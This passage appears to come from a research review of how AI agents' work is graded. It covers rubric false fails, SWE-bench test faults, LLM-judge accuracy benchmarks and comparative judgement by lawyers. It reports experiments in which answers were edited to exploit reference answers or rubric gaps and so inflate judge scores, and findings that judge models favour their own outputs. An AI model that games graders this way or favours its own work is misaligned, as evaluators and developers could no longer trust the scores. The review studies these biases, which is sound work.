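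Dixit and Hosseini measured how one feature of a rubric changes scores. Some criteria give full points for meeting "at least one of the following" items. They split each of these into separate criteria, divided the points equally and graded the same answers again. In conversations with such a criterion, scores fell by 8 to 16 points, depending on the models used. For 52 of the 219 criteria of this type, the answer met exactly one item, so it earned full points before the split and only a fraction afterwards.

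They recommend splitting criteria that bundle several requirements, though they accept that the original wording may be what the physician intended. Splitting is risky when the items are alternatives. "Uses ARIMA, boosted trees or another suitable model" accepts any sound choice, while separate leaves for ARIMA and boosted trees would take marks from every agent that used only one of them. People who write hierarchical rubrics are especially likely to make this mistake because they routinely break criteria into smaller ones.

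Human audits have been more favourable to rubrics. For *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of agent tasks, auditors reviewed the rubrics for 180 tasks and judged that the vast majority matched the intended ability, covered the main conditions for success and relied on evidence the grader could see. But the auditors weren't asked whether the rubrics would fail a valid alternative solution. A rubric that describes one good solution in detail could meet all three criteria.

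### Coding tests as an analogy

Audits of coding benchmarks offer an analogy, though unit tests are not rubrics. Each SWE-bench task comes from a bug that developers had already fixed in an open-source project. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that the tests come from the same change as the fix. They fail before the fix and pass after it. The tests can therefore depend on details of that fix, just as a rubric criterion can depend on details of a reference solution.

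OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a corrected selection of 500 tasks. In February 2026 it stopped recommending the benchmark, in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model could not solve consistently in 64 runs. Blockchain News gives the results:

| Finding | Share of the 138 audited problems |
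|---|---|
| Serious fault in the tests or the problem description | 59.4% |
| Tests demand implementation details that the description never mentions | 35.5% |
| Tests check for functions that the description never asks for | 18.8% |

The last two rows are parts of the first. Both kinds of test can reject a correct solution. In one problem, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, but the description didn't mention that name. An agent that wrote the same function under another name would fail.

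OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, and faulty tests are a common reason for failing, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. If OpenAI's judgements are right, at least 82 of the 500 problems (16.4%) are faulty. The true share is higher if any of the 362 problems it did not audit have similar faults.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Hyrax (2026), a software company, reports that an automated check flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks (27.4%) and five experienced engineers flagged 249 (34.1%).

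The 30% figure in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* includes vague and misleading tasks as well as over-strict tests, so it is not a false-fail rate. An independent audit described in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable because the task was ambiguous or the tests were too narrow. Some tests required the exact class names the original developers had chosen. Since that range combines both causes, over-specific tests alone probably account for less.

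An over-specific unit test does more damage than an over-specific leaf because it fails the whole task, while a leaf removes only its share of the score. An LLM judge may also overlook a difference in naming that would stop a program from running. But a rubric for a long task may have hundreds of method criteria, so small losses can add up. The coding audits are good evidence that graders derived from one solution often reject other valid ones, but their percentages can't be applied to rubrics.

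### How to measure false fails for unforeseen solutions

None of these audits measures how often a hierarchical rubric rejects sound work done in an unexpected way. Reviewing only rejected work would not reveal this rate. Suppose agents submit 1,000 pieces of work, of which 200 are sound, and the grader rejects 40 of the sound ones and 760 of the others. Only 5% of its 800 rejections are mistakes, but it rejected 20% of the sound work. To find the 20% figure, auditors have to start with sound work and count how much of it the grader rejects.

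An audit could do this in six steps:

1. Choose tasks with more than one sound method. Before anyone sees the submissions, ask each rubric's author to describe the solutions they expect.
2. Collect submissions from several model families and from people who have been told to try different methods. A single model may keep returning to the same approach.
3. Have experts who have not seen the rubric decide whether each submission meets the need, with an independent test of the result where possible. For the warehouse forecast, this could be its error on a year of data that neither the agent nor the rubric's author has seen.
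4. Have other experts compare the submissions with the authors' descriptions and label each method as anticipated or unforeseen.
5. Grade everything with the rubric, using both an LLM judge and human graders who apply the criteria as written. If the human graders also fail a sound submission, the criterion is probably at fault. If only the model fails it, the judge is, which is the kind of error that *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) studies by taking rubrics as given.
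6. Include unsound submissions of both kinds, because a grader that passes everything would have no false fails.

The main result would be a difference between two rates:

excess false fails = share of sound unforeseen work rejected − share of sound anticipated work rejected

The second rate is a control, since a harsh rubric might reject sound work of every kind. Faros AI, a software company, uses a similar control. When it grades code that failed a benchmark's tests, it also grades the official fix with the same rubric, and it blames the rubric if the fix scores badly. A rubric gives a score rather than a pass or fail, so auditors would have to set a pass mark in advance or compare the average scores of equally good submissions.

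If the two rates were 15% and 5%, such an audit would need about 140 sound submissions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more if many submissions came from the same few tasks. PaperBench estimates that expert grading costs $1,200 per attempt, so having each of the 280 submissions graded once by an expert would cost about $336,000.

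In a smaller audit, an expert could check a random sample of failed leaves in the rubric tree to see whether the work satisfied each leaf's parent requirement in some other way. At 15 minutes per leaf and $100 an hour, 300 leaves would cost $7,500. The audit would estimate the share of failed leaves that were mistakes and identify the criteria that most need rewording, but it would not measure the share of sound work that the rubric rejects. Models could do a first pass, like the auditor agents in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), which read an agent's output and action log to separate faults in the benchmark from the agent's own mistakes. People would still have to confirm the results, because models agree poorly about faulty criteria.

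An auditor could also change only the method in a submission. Skalnes and colleagues edited answers to satisfy one rubric and measured the effect on another. An auditor could instead take a sound ARIMA submission, replace the model with boosted trees of equal accuracy, and grade it again. Any leaf that changed from pass to fail would depend on the method. This avoids having to find two submissions of equal quality, but it tests only the alternatives the auditor thinks of. It would therefore work best alongside attempts by agents that are free to choose their own methods.

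## Tests of how accurately language models apply criteria

A judge can misapply a fair criterion. To measure how often this happens, researchers have experts grade work against a rubric and compare a model's verdicts with theirs. The expert's verdict on a criterion, called its *gold label*, records whether the work meets the criterion as written, so these tests detect a judge's mistakes but not a defective criterion. For example, if a leaf requires ARIMA, the gold label for a boosted-tree forecast is a fail, and a judge that fails the forecast counts as correct.

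### How researchers score a judge

Suppose experts find that a submission meets 100 of the 200 leaves in its rubric. A model judge passes 85 of those 100, and also passes 10 of the 100 that the submission doesn't meet. Researchers use several measures to describe such a result:

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| False-fail rate | Share of met criteria that the judge fails | 15/100 = 0.15 |
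| False-pass rate | Share of unmet criteria that the judge passes | 10/100 = 0.10 |
| Precision | Share of the judge's passes that are correct | 85/95 = 0.89 |
| Recall | Share of met criteria that the judge passes | 85/100 = 0.85 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.87 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of recall and the share of unmet criteria that the judge fails | (0.85 + 0.90) ÷ 2 = 0.875 |

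F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, and it also depends on how much of the rubric the work meets. If the submission met only 20 of the 200 leaves and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the judge would give 18 false passes and 17 correct ones. F1 would fall to 0.62, while balanced accuracy would remain 0.875. F1 scores from different collections of work are therefore hard to compare.

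### JudgeEval

PaperBench came with its own test of judges, JudgeEval. Starace and colleagues took partial replications of five papers, four from the benchmark and one from a separate development set. They had written some of these from scratch and made others by modifying the original authors' code. They graded every leaf by hand, then ran SimpleJudge on the same work with five OpenAI models. The table gives F1, averaged over the papers:

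| Judge model | Overall | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

The o1 model scored only slightly higher than o3-mini and cost more than twelve times as much, so Starace and colleagues used o3-mini for their main results. They considered its score of 0.72 on code leaves acceptable, but agents earned nearly all their marks on those leaves.

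Code is probably the hardest to grade because the judge has to work out what a program does without running it. For a Result Match leaf, the judge compares numbers in an output file with those in the paper. For an Execution leaf, it can often find the answer in the log. For a Code Development leaf, it may have to follow a value through several files, and one small mistake in any of them can make the implementation wrong. SimpleJudge's ten-file limit may also have excluded relevant code. Experts face some of the same difficulties, so the gold labels for code may be less reliable too.

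JudgeEval is now mainly of historical interest because its judges date from 2024 and early 2025. It was also a small test, covering only five papers. These give thousands of leaves, but leaves from one submission share the same code and are not independent evidence. Starace and colleagues treated the human grades as correct, so any human mistakes count against the model. Some submissions started from the original papers' code, so the test gives little evidence about how the judge treats an implementation with an unusual structure.

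### RuVerBench

Peng, Qi and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Tencent introduced a larger and more recent test, RuVerBench, in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026). It contains 2,458 criteria with human verdicts. Of these, 1,615 apply to "deep research" reports, which are long answers that an agent writes after searching for sources. The other 843 apply to records of coding agents' work. The reports average 7,100 tokens and the coding records 49,400.

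The criteria came from four existing benchmarks. The researchers removed about 6% of them as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a demand for "the most up-to-date information" with no date given. They also excluded criteria that combined several independent conditions. Two groups of people then separately labelled every remaining item. They agreed on 90.4% of the items (Cohen's kappa 0.81), and the researchers settled disagreements by rechecking the evidence. The labelling took about 500 hours.

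Eighteen models then graded the same items, one criterion per request. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent for nine of them, averaged over the categories of criteria in each domain:

| Judge | Deep research | Agentic coding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.8 | 83.8 |
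| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.4 | 83.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human annotators, average of two groups | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best models came close to the average human score in both domains. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because the final labels came from their verdicts. But the hired annotators alone scored 94.8% on coding, over five points above the best model.

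The choice of model matters much more for coding than for research reports. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, scored within seven points of the best model on reports but almost 18 points behind it on coding. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to the length and contents of the coding records. An agent may try something, undo it and try again, and the judge has to keep track of the whole sequence.

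Accuracy also depends on the type of criterion. In deep research, judges did worse on reasoning and factual evidence than on format and numbers. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 95.1% on format and 86.4% on logic. In coding, judges did worse on criteria about tool use and project rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% on tool use and at least 86% on every other category. The coding category scores are rough because only 145 of the 843 criteria were unmet, or about 36 per category. One more mistake on an unmet criterion would lower a typical category score by about 1.4 points.

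RuVerBench's coding criteria mostly cover the agent's conduct, such as whether it read a file before editing it, while PaperBench's Code Development leaves cover whether an implementation is correct. Judges' weaker results on coding in both benchmarks suggest that they have trouble with long technical material, but RuVerBench does not measure how well today's judges read finished code.

### What kinds of mistake judges make

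Peng and colleagues reviewed the strongest models' errors and found two main types. One type is *partial satisfaction*, in which the judge accepts work that meets only part of the criterion. For example, one criterion required all the information in a report to fall between 2019 and 2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the report because the report's stated time frame met the criterion, but missed older evidence in the text.

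In *requirement expansion*, the judge adds a demand that the criterion does not contain. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described GitHub's filters for code matching public repositories, because the answer did not explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard, although the gold label was a pass. Requirement expansion could lead a judge to fail the boosted trees even under the reworded warehouse rubric.

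The errors made by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% in deep research and 20.6% in coding. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding, where it often treated optional conditions as compulsory, and lenient on reports, while Claude Opus 4.7 was the opposite. Replacing a judge with an equally accurate model could therefore still shift a benchmark's scores.

Telling the judge to accept equivalent wording did not reliably help in a test of six models on a fifth of the data. For deep research, two models improved by about two points and the other four lost up to 2.5. For coding, five of the six got worse, by as much as 8.1 points. A strict instruction lowered Kimi K2.6's coding score by 9.2 points and raised Qwen3.5-27B's by 11.8. These results show that a prompt tuned for one judge may be wrong for another, but the exact figures deserve little weight because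 the standard prompt for reports already asked for equivalence in meaning and the coding subset probably contained only about 30 unmet criteria.

RuVerBench probably understates the errors that judges make in ordinary use, because its designers removed ambiguous criteria. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for difficult cases among 3,486 criteria for chat responses. Its "easy" and "hard" subsets both contain criteria that four judge models disagreed about when they graded the whole list at once. In the easy subset, the four agreed when they graded each criterion separately. In the hard subset, they still disagreed, but two further models reached the same verdict.

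GPT-4o's balanced accuracy fell from 84.4% on the easy subset to 56.0% on the hard one, close to guessing. Among newer models, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.0% on the hard subset, GPT-5.1 72.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 55.7%. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 84.8%, but it was one of the two models that had set the labels.

Models produced most of the labels behind these scores, and the labels matched human verdicts in 85% of a sample of 160. The hard subset contains only disputed cases, so the 56% score does not represent GPT-4o's usual accuracy. On 506 criteria labelled by people, the four judges were right 96.6% of the time when they were unanimous, but their majority vote was right only 69.5% of the time when they disagreed. A benchmark could therefore send the disputed leaves to a person and accept the judges' verdicts on the rest.

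### How errors on leaves change the total

Let *s* be the share of the rubric's weight that the work really earns, *a* the false-pass rate and *b* the false-fail rate. If the error rates are the same throughout the rubric, the judge awards 1 − b of the weight that the work has earned and a of the weight that it has not:

expected score = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a = a + s(1 − a − b)

With a = 0.10 and b = 0.15, this gives:

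| True score | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 1.00 | 0.85 |

Suppose a judge wrongly passes 10% of unmet criteria (a = 0.10) and wrongly fails 15% of met ones (b = 0.15). On average, its errors raise scores below a ÷ (a + b), which is 0.40, and lower scores above it. Near 0.40 the errors cancel, so the total can be accurate even when many verdicts are wrong. The errors also multiply the gap between two agents by 1 − a − b, or 0.75, so agents that are really 60 points apart appear 45 points apart.

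This factor equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so it can be calculated from RuVerBench's results. With GPT-5.4, whose balanced accuracy on coding is 89.4%, a real gap of ten points between agents would appear as about eight. With Qwen3.5-9B, at 71.6%, it would appear as about four. Neither judge would change the order of the agents on average, provided its error rates were the same for all of them.

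A judge's error rates vary with the work it grades. In PaperBench's early results, the first o3-mini agent scored only 5.1% on Code Development leaves. A judge with a false-pass rate of 10% would have given even worthless code about 10%, so the judge's false-pass rate on those attempts must have been around 5% or less. Many of the attempts contained little code, and missing code is easier to reject than code that is plausible but faulty.

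A judge can rank two agents in the wrong order if its error rates differ between them. Suppose a conventional agent deserves 60% and an unconventional one deserves 65%. The judge passes 10% of unmet leaves for both, but it fails 10% of the conventional agent's met leaves and 25% of the unconventional agent's, because it has trouble recognising unfamiliar code. On average, the conventional agent would score 58% and the unconventional one about 52%.

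Random errors affect the score less when a rubric has more leaves. Suppose a rubric has 416 equally weighted leaves, the PaperBench average, and a submission meets half of them. If grading errors are independent and occur at the rates in the table above, they would give the submission's score a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. With 69 leaves, it would be 4 points. Averaging over twenty papers would reduce it further.

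That reassurance depends on the judge's errors being independent across leaves. A judge that misunderstands how a repository stores its results might fail every leaf that relies on them. If the errors on any two leaves had a correlation of just 0.05, the standard deviation for 416 leaves would be 7.5 points, and adding leaves would never bring it below 7.4.

Asking the judge again does not remove shared errors. Peng and colleagues had models grade each criterion up to nine times and took the majority vote. Most of the benefit came within three to five votes, with gains of up to 4.5 points on coding. GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points with three votes but lost 3.6 with nine.

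The researchers explained the loss by dividing the coding criteria into those that GPT-OSS-120B usually graded correctly over the nine attempts (80.2%) and those that it usually got wrong (19.8%). In the second group, a single attempt was right only 10.5% of the time, so voting made a wrong answer even more likely. A panel of different models has a better chance of correcting such errors, because the strongest judges often make different errors.

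### Judges that fix on a reference

Some shared errors come from the material that researchers give judges to help them. *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how reference answers and rubrics can mislead judges. It defines *solution fixation* as penalising valid solutions that differ from the reference, and *criteria loophole bias* as overlooking qualities that the rubric doesn't list.

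Their first experiment used 1,056 pairs of answers across 12 kinds of task, with one answer in each pair known to be better. Providing a reference answer raised the accuracy of all six judge models by 0.6 to 4.7 points. The researchers then had a model edit the worse answer to exploit the reference. On these pairs, the judges were 0.2 to 4.5 points less accurate with the reference than without it. Rubrics also made most judges more accurate on the original answers, but made all six less accurate on answers edited to exploit the rubric.

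A second experiment isolated particular biases in 400 longer pieces of work. For creative writing, the researchers edited stories to borrow features of the reference or to exploit gaps in the criteria. They counted how often a story's score rose by at least half a point:

| Judge | Unedited stories | Borrowed from the reference | Exploited gaps in the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% | 19% | 15% |
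| Qwen2.5-32B | 15% | 45% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 44% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | 19% | 52% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8% | 53% | 18% |

The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Li and colleagues found them more vulnerable than the others and suggest that longer reasoning gives the reference more influence. In a test with Olympiad mathematics, the judge had to locate the error in a faulty solution. QwQ-32B missed 47% of the errors it had previously found when the solution was edited to borrow from the reference, compared with 11% when the solution was unedited.

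The experiment is only indirect evidence that judges reject unforeseen solutions. It shows that work gains marks by resembling the reference, which produces false passes. Testing for false fails would require judges to grade sound work that uses a different method. Such work presumably scores lower if resemblance earns marks, but Li and colleagues did not measure how much lower. The models are also old, none of the work came from agents on long tasks, and the judges gave numerical scores rather than yes-or-no verdicts for most of the tasks.

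### Why an answer key still helps

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) argues for giving judges a reference. Lin's "rubric" includes the official answer as well as the criteria. Six configurations of two inexpensive models (GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort) answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. The same six then graded all the answers three times, along with a blank sheet and a sheet of official answers.

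The choice of judge barely affected the scores. Differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation, and differences between judges for 0.2%. Six configurations of stronger models gave similar scores. A blank sheet always scored zero, and the official answers averaged 99%.

Lin then removed parts of the grading material for 12 of the questions. The *intraclass correlation* measures agreement between judges. It is 1 when they are interchangeable and close to 0 when a score depends mostly on who graded the answer.

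| Material given to the judges | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Criteria and official answer | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

The judges also gave marks 7.4 percentage points higher when they did not have the official answer. Nearly all the benefit came from that answer, and the detailed criteria added nothing measurable. However, the sample was small, and only five of the 12 questions clearly separated strong answers from weak ones.

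The study also had no human graders, so it measures agreement between judges rather than their accuracy. Six judges with the same answer key could all reject a good answer that differs from it. The sheet of official answers can't reveal this error because it matches the key exactly.

Together, the work of Li and colleagues and that of Lin suggest that an answer key makes judges more consistent but also biases them towards one solution. That trade-off is worthwhile for an exam question with a known answer, and reasonable for PaperBench, where the paper serves as the answer key and following its method is part of the task. For the warehouse forecast, an answer key could do more harm than good, because a reference solution based on ARIMA gives the judge little help in deciding whether boosted trees are acceptable.

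### Judges that favour their own work

A model may also be more lenient when it grades its own output. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested 12 models as both writers and judges. To avoid relying on anyone's opinion, they began with criteria that a program can check. These included formatting instructions, such as a ban on commas, and unit tests for 177 programming problems, where the judge had to read the code and decide whether it passed.

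Their main measure is a ratio:

self-preference ratio = false-pass rate on the judge's own work ÷ average false-pass rate on work by unrelated models

A value of 1 means no favouritism, and a generally lenient judge can still score 1. On the programming problems, most judges scored significantly above 1:

| Judge | Accuracy of verdicts | Self-preference ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 |
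| GPT-OSS-120B | 91% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 0.8 |

GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate, despite its high ratio. It rarely passed other models' faulty code, so even a moderate number of mistakes on its own code produces a large ratio. On the formatting instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two of these were statistically significant.

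Strong models might simply make subtler mistakes, which any judge would miss. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the problems by how hard they were to judge. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. GPT-OSS-120B's ratio fell to 1.1 and 2.0 in the two hardest groups, so difficulty explains much of its apparent favouritism.

A judge may favour its own code even without recognising its own style. If a model misreads a problem when writing the code, it is likely to misread it again when grading. The effect on the score is the same in both cases, and so is the remedy of using a different model as judge.

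The bias also appeared on HealthBench's medical criteria, where GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points more than expected from its usual leniency, and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11 more. These results were measured against a majority vote of five models, not human verdicts. The bias affected criteria about communication and emergency referrals more than criteria about accuracy, and criteria that subtract marks more than those that add them.

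Using a panel of five models from different companies reduced self-preference on the formatting instructions but did not eliminate it. Lin found no self-preference in the exam study, perhaps because the official answers gave the judges less discretion. However, 24 questions may be too few to detect a small effect.

PaperBench's main results could be affected by this problem, because o3-mini graded its own attempts and those of o1 and GPT-4o, which are also OpenAI models. Nobody has measured the effect there. Suppose two agents should both score 20%, and the judge wrongly fails 15% of the leaves that each agent meets. If it also wrongly passes 10% of the unmet leaves for an agent built on a related model, but only 5% for the other agent, they will score 25% and 21%.

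### Fine and coarse grading

Starace and colleagues tried *pruning* the rubric to avoid the cost of grading every leaf separately. They merged each branch below a chosen depth into a single item containing the text of all its criteria, and the judge gave each item one score between 0 and 1.

On one submission, pruning the rubric at depth 3 cut the cost of grading tenfold and gave a total score close to the full rubric's. Starace and colleagues call the result preliminary and mention other cases where the pruned judge performed poorly. A similar total is weak evidence of accurate grading, since false passes and false fails can cancel out. A better test would compare the judge's score for each merged branch with a human's.

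Pruning of this kind would not necessarily help unforeseen solutions, because the merged item still contains every method criterion from the original leaves. A judge that follows it closely will deduct marks for the same departures from the expected method.

Another way to save money is *batching*, in which the judge receives several criteria in one request but still gives a separate verdict on each. For deep research reports, Peng and colleagues found that batching had small and mixed effects at most batch sizes. For coding records, however, putting four criteria in each request lowered balanced accuracy by 15.7 points for Seed 2.0 Pro, 23.0 for GLM-5.1 and 31.3 for Kimi K2.6. Pan and colleagues likewise found that judges of chat responses were more accurate when given one criterion at a time than when given the whole list.

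Li and colleagues found a possible reason when they tested judges on role-play dialogues to which they had added up to 20 faults. A judge that assessed all aspects together reported no more than about 15 faults, however many there were. When it assessed one aspect at a time, this limit disappeared, but it reported one or two faults in dialogues that had none. Separate requests may therefore catch more bad work but also wrongly fail more good work. Pombal and colleagues also found slightly more self-preference when judges saw one criterion at a time.

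These results favour fine-grained grading for long technical work, at least with the judges of early 2026. They do not show how detailed the rubric should be, because batching leaves the criteria unchanged. Testing whether better judges can grade accurately with broader criteria, as PaperBench's designers expect, would require a detailed and a broad rubric for the same work, with human grades for both.

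Giving the judge tools may help more than changing the size of the criteria. Starace and colleagues cite earlier evidence that judges built as agents were more accurate on some tasks than judges that only read and answer. A judge that could run code could call a function on a small input and look at the result instead of predicting what the function does. This would address the weakest part of PaperBench's grading and could show that an unfamiliar implementation works.

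## Experiments comparing rubrics with judgement of the whole work

Even a perfectly accurate judge can't credit a quality that the rubric's author left out. *Comparative judgement* avoids this problem by using no separate criteria. An expert compares two complete pieces of work and decides which is better. Supporters of the method argue, much as Sadler did, that experts recognise good work more reliably than they can list what makes it good.

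The psychologist Louis Thurstone observed in 1927 that people compare two things more reliably than they assign a value to one alone. Education researchers later applied this idea to essays. They argue that comparing takes less mental effort than scoring and captures qualities that are hard to define in advance, such as persuasiveness and creativity. OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks in many fields, also uses comparisons.

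Researchers usually turn the choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each piece of work i a strength θᵢ and assumes that the chance of a judge preferring i to j depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(i preferred to j) = exp(θᵢ) ÷ (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

For example, if judges prefer one report to another two times out of three, the preferred report's strength is higher by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

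It is hard to test whether judging the whole work is better than using a rubric, because each method is itself a definition of quality. In law, the result of a case isn't a reliable measure either, since a strong brief can lose on bad facts. For *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore produced answers of three intended levels of quality and checked which method recovered the intended order.

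### Lawyers using both methods

The researchers took 30 tasks from Harvey's BigLaw Bench, 16 on transactions and 14 on litigation. Each came with a flat rubric of 2 to 26 criteria, including penalties. For each task, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write 50 answers at each of three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". The instructions for an answer set the same level for six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance).

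The researchers kept the differences between quality levels small so that comparing answers would not be too easy. In a check, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent answer to the good one 69 times out of 100, and the good answer to the intermediate one 67 times out of 100.

Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience then graded the answers. Eleven worked at two large US firms, and the data company Snorkel AI recruited the other 40. For each task they took on, the lawyers received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared each pair. They alternated between the methods and never used both on the same task. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

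| Measure | Rubric | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers: rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Lawyers: share of pairs with the intended better answer ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Lawyers: median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| GPT-5.4: rank correlation with the intended order | −0.250 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4: share of pairs with the intended better answer ahead | 42.7% | 59.9% |

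The lawyers' advantage from comparing looks much larger on the first measure than the modest one on the second, because the first pools many judgements before ranking the levels. On each task, an average of 17 lawyers compared any two levels. If each lawyer is right 67% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. Pooling helps rubric scores less because all the lawyers apply the same criteria, so adding more scores only brings the average closer to whatever those criteria measure.

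Lawyers often disagreed. A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the others in 66.2% of cases, and two lawyers picked at random favoured the same quality level 55.3% of the time. These figures describe agreement about quality levels, since the lawyers mostly saw different answers. Rubric scores were moderately reliable (0.442) on the few answers that more than one lawyer scored. Two lawyers almost never compared the same pair of answers, so the experiment can't show which method makes experts agree more.

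The lawyers spent about 242 hours on the work. Yang and colleagues value this time at $48,500, counting $1,000 an hour for the firms' lawyers, who worked unpaid, and $125 an hour for the others. That total corresponds to only about 21 hours from the firms' lawyers.

Seven other models also recovered the intended order better by comparing answers than by scoring them with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 favoured the answer intended to be better in 89.0% of comparisons, but its rubric scores did so in only 46.5% of pairs. However, GPT-5.4's rankings of the levels correlated only weakly with the lawyers' rankings, at 0.375 for comparisons and 0.200 for rubrics, so neither result justifies replacing the lawyers with that model.

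### Why the rubric scores recovered so little

When Yang and colleagues compared the lawyers' scores on individual positive criteria for answers at different quality levels, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Between excellent and good answers, the excellent one got more points 13.3% of the time and fewer points 11.1% of the time. In a sample of five rubrics, most criteria concerned completeness, which may explain the ties, since a strong model told to write an "intermediate" answer may still mention most of the required points.

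With GPT-5.4 as judge, the penalties cancelled out the gains:

| Average points from GPT-5.4 | Intermediate | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive criteria | 9.4 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Penalties | −1.9 | −2.3 | −3.0 |
| Total | 7.5 | 7.6 | 7.3 |

Better answers earned more points but also received more deductions, perhaps because they contained more text to object to. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 ranked the excellent level above the intermediate one on 83% of tasks, up from 37%. Removing the lawyers' deductions raised the same figure only from 57% to 63%. A developer using a rubric with penalties should therefore check the positive and negative points separately.

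### The effect of length

The excellent answers were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones. Choosing the longer answer would have recovered the intended order in 99.3% of comparisons, far more often than the lawyers did and more often than any method in the experiment. Recovering the order is therefore weak evidence of good judgement.

To find out how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues had Claude rewrite the lower-quality answers to be longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the original lawyers then repeated 300 comparisons. Their preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

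A simple model divides the original preference into an effect of length, L, and everything else, Q. It assumes that reversing the lengths reverses L and leaves Q unchanged:

before: 0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

after: 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

Solving these gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070, so about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference above chance was associated with length. With lengths balanced, they would have preferred the excellent answer 57.0% of the time. That is close to the 54.2% for rubrics, but the two figures come from different sets of answers, and no lawyer scored the lengthened answers with a rubric.

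This doesn't prove that the lawyers mistook length for quality, because a longer legal answer may cover more exceptions, and some of the lengthened "intermediate" answers may have been better than the excellent ones. Q is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 13.2 percentage points.

Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience chose the intended better answer 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. For the more experienced group, comparison beat rubric scoring by only five points. If comparison worked because experts have knowledge they can't put into words, the most experienced lawyers should have gained most from it. The result therefore fits better with Thurstone's explanation that comparing is easier, although the more experienced group contained only seven lawyers. Senior lawyers may also be less impressed by long answers.

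### Objections from legal grading

In *SoK*, a review of methods for grading written legal answers, Nagl (2026) makes three objections to the experiment. He works on rubric judges and discloses that this may affect his reading of the evidence.

His first objection is that the instructions raised or lowered all six qualities together. Real answers are mixed, perhaps deep but imprecise, which makes them harder to compare. Yang and colleagues tested this with 1,500 pairs of answers whose qualities varied separately, though one answer in each pair was still better on average. GPT-5.4 favoured the better answer in 58% of comparisons and 45% of pairs of rubric scores, about the same gap as before. No lawyers judged these answers, so the objection still applies to the human results.

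Nagl also points out that nobody had validated the rubrics on graded answers. The poor scores may therefore reflect problems with these 30 rubrics rather than with rubrics in general, as Yang and colleagues accept. Finally, he objects that real answers differ in which issues they discuss, and rubrics are good at detecting that. In this experiment, one model wrote every answer with the same instructions apart from the quality setting, so the answers may have differed less in coverage than answers by different people would.

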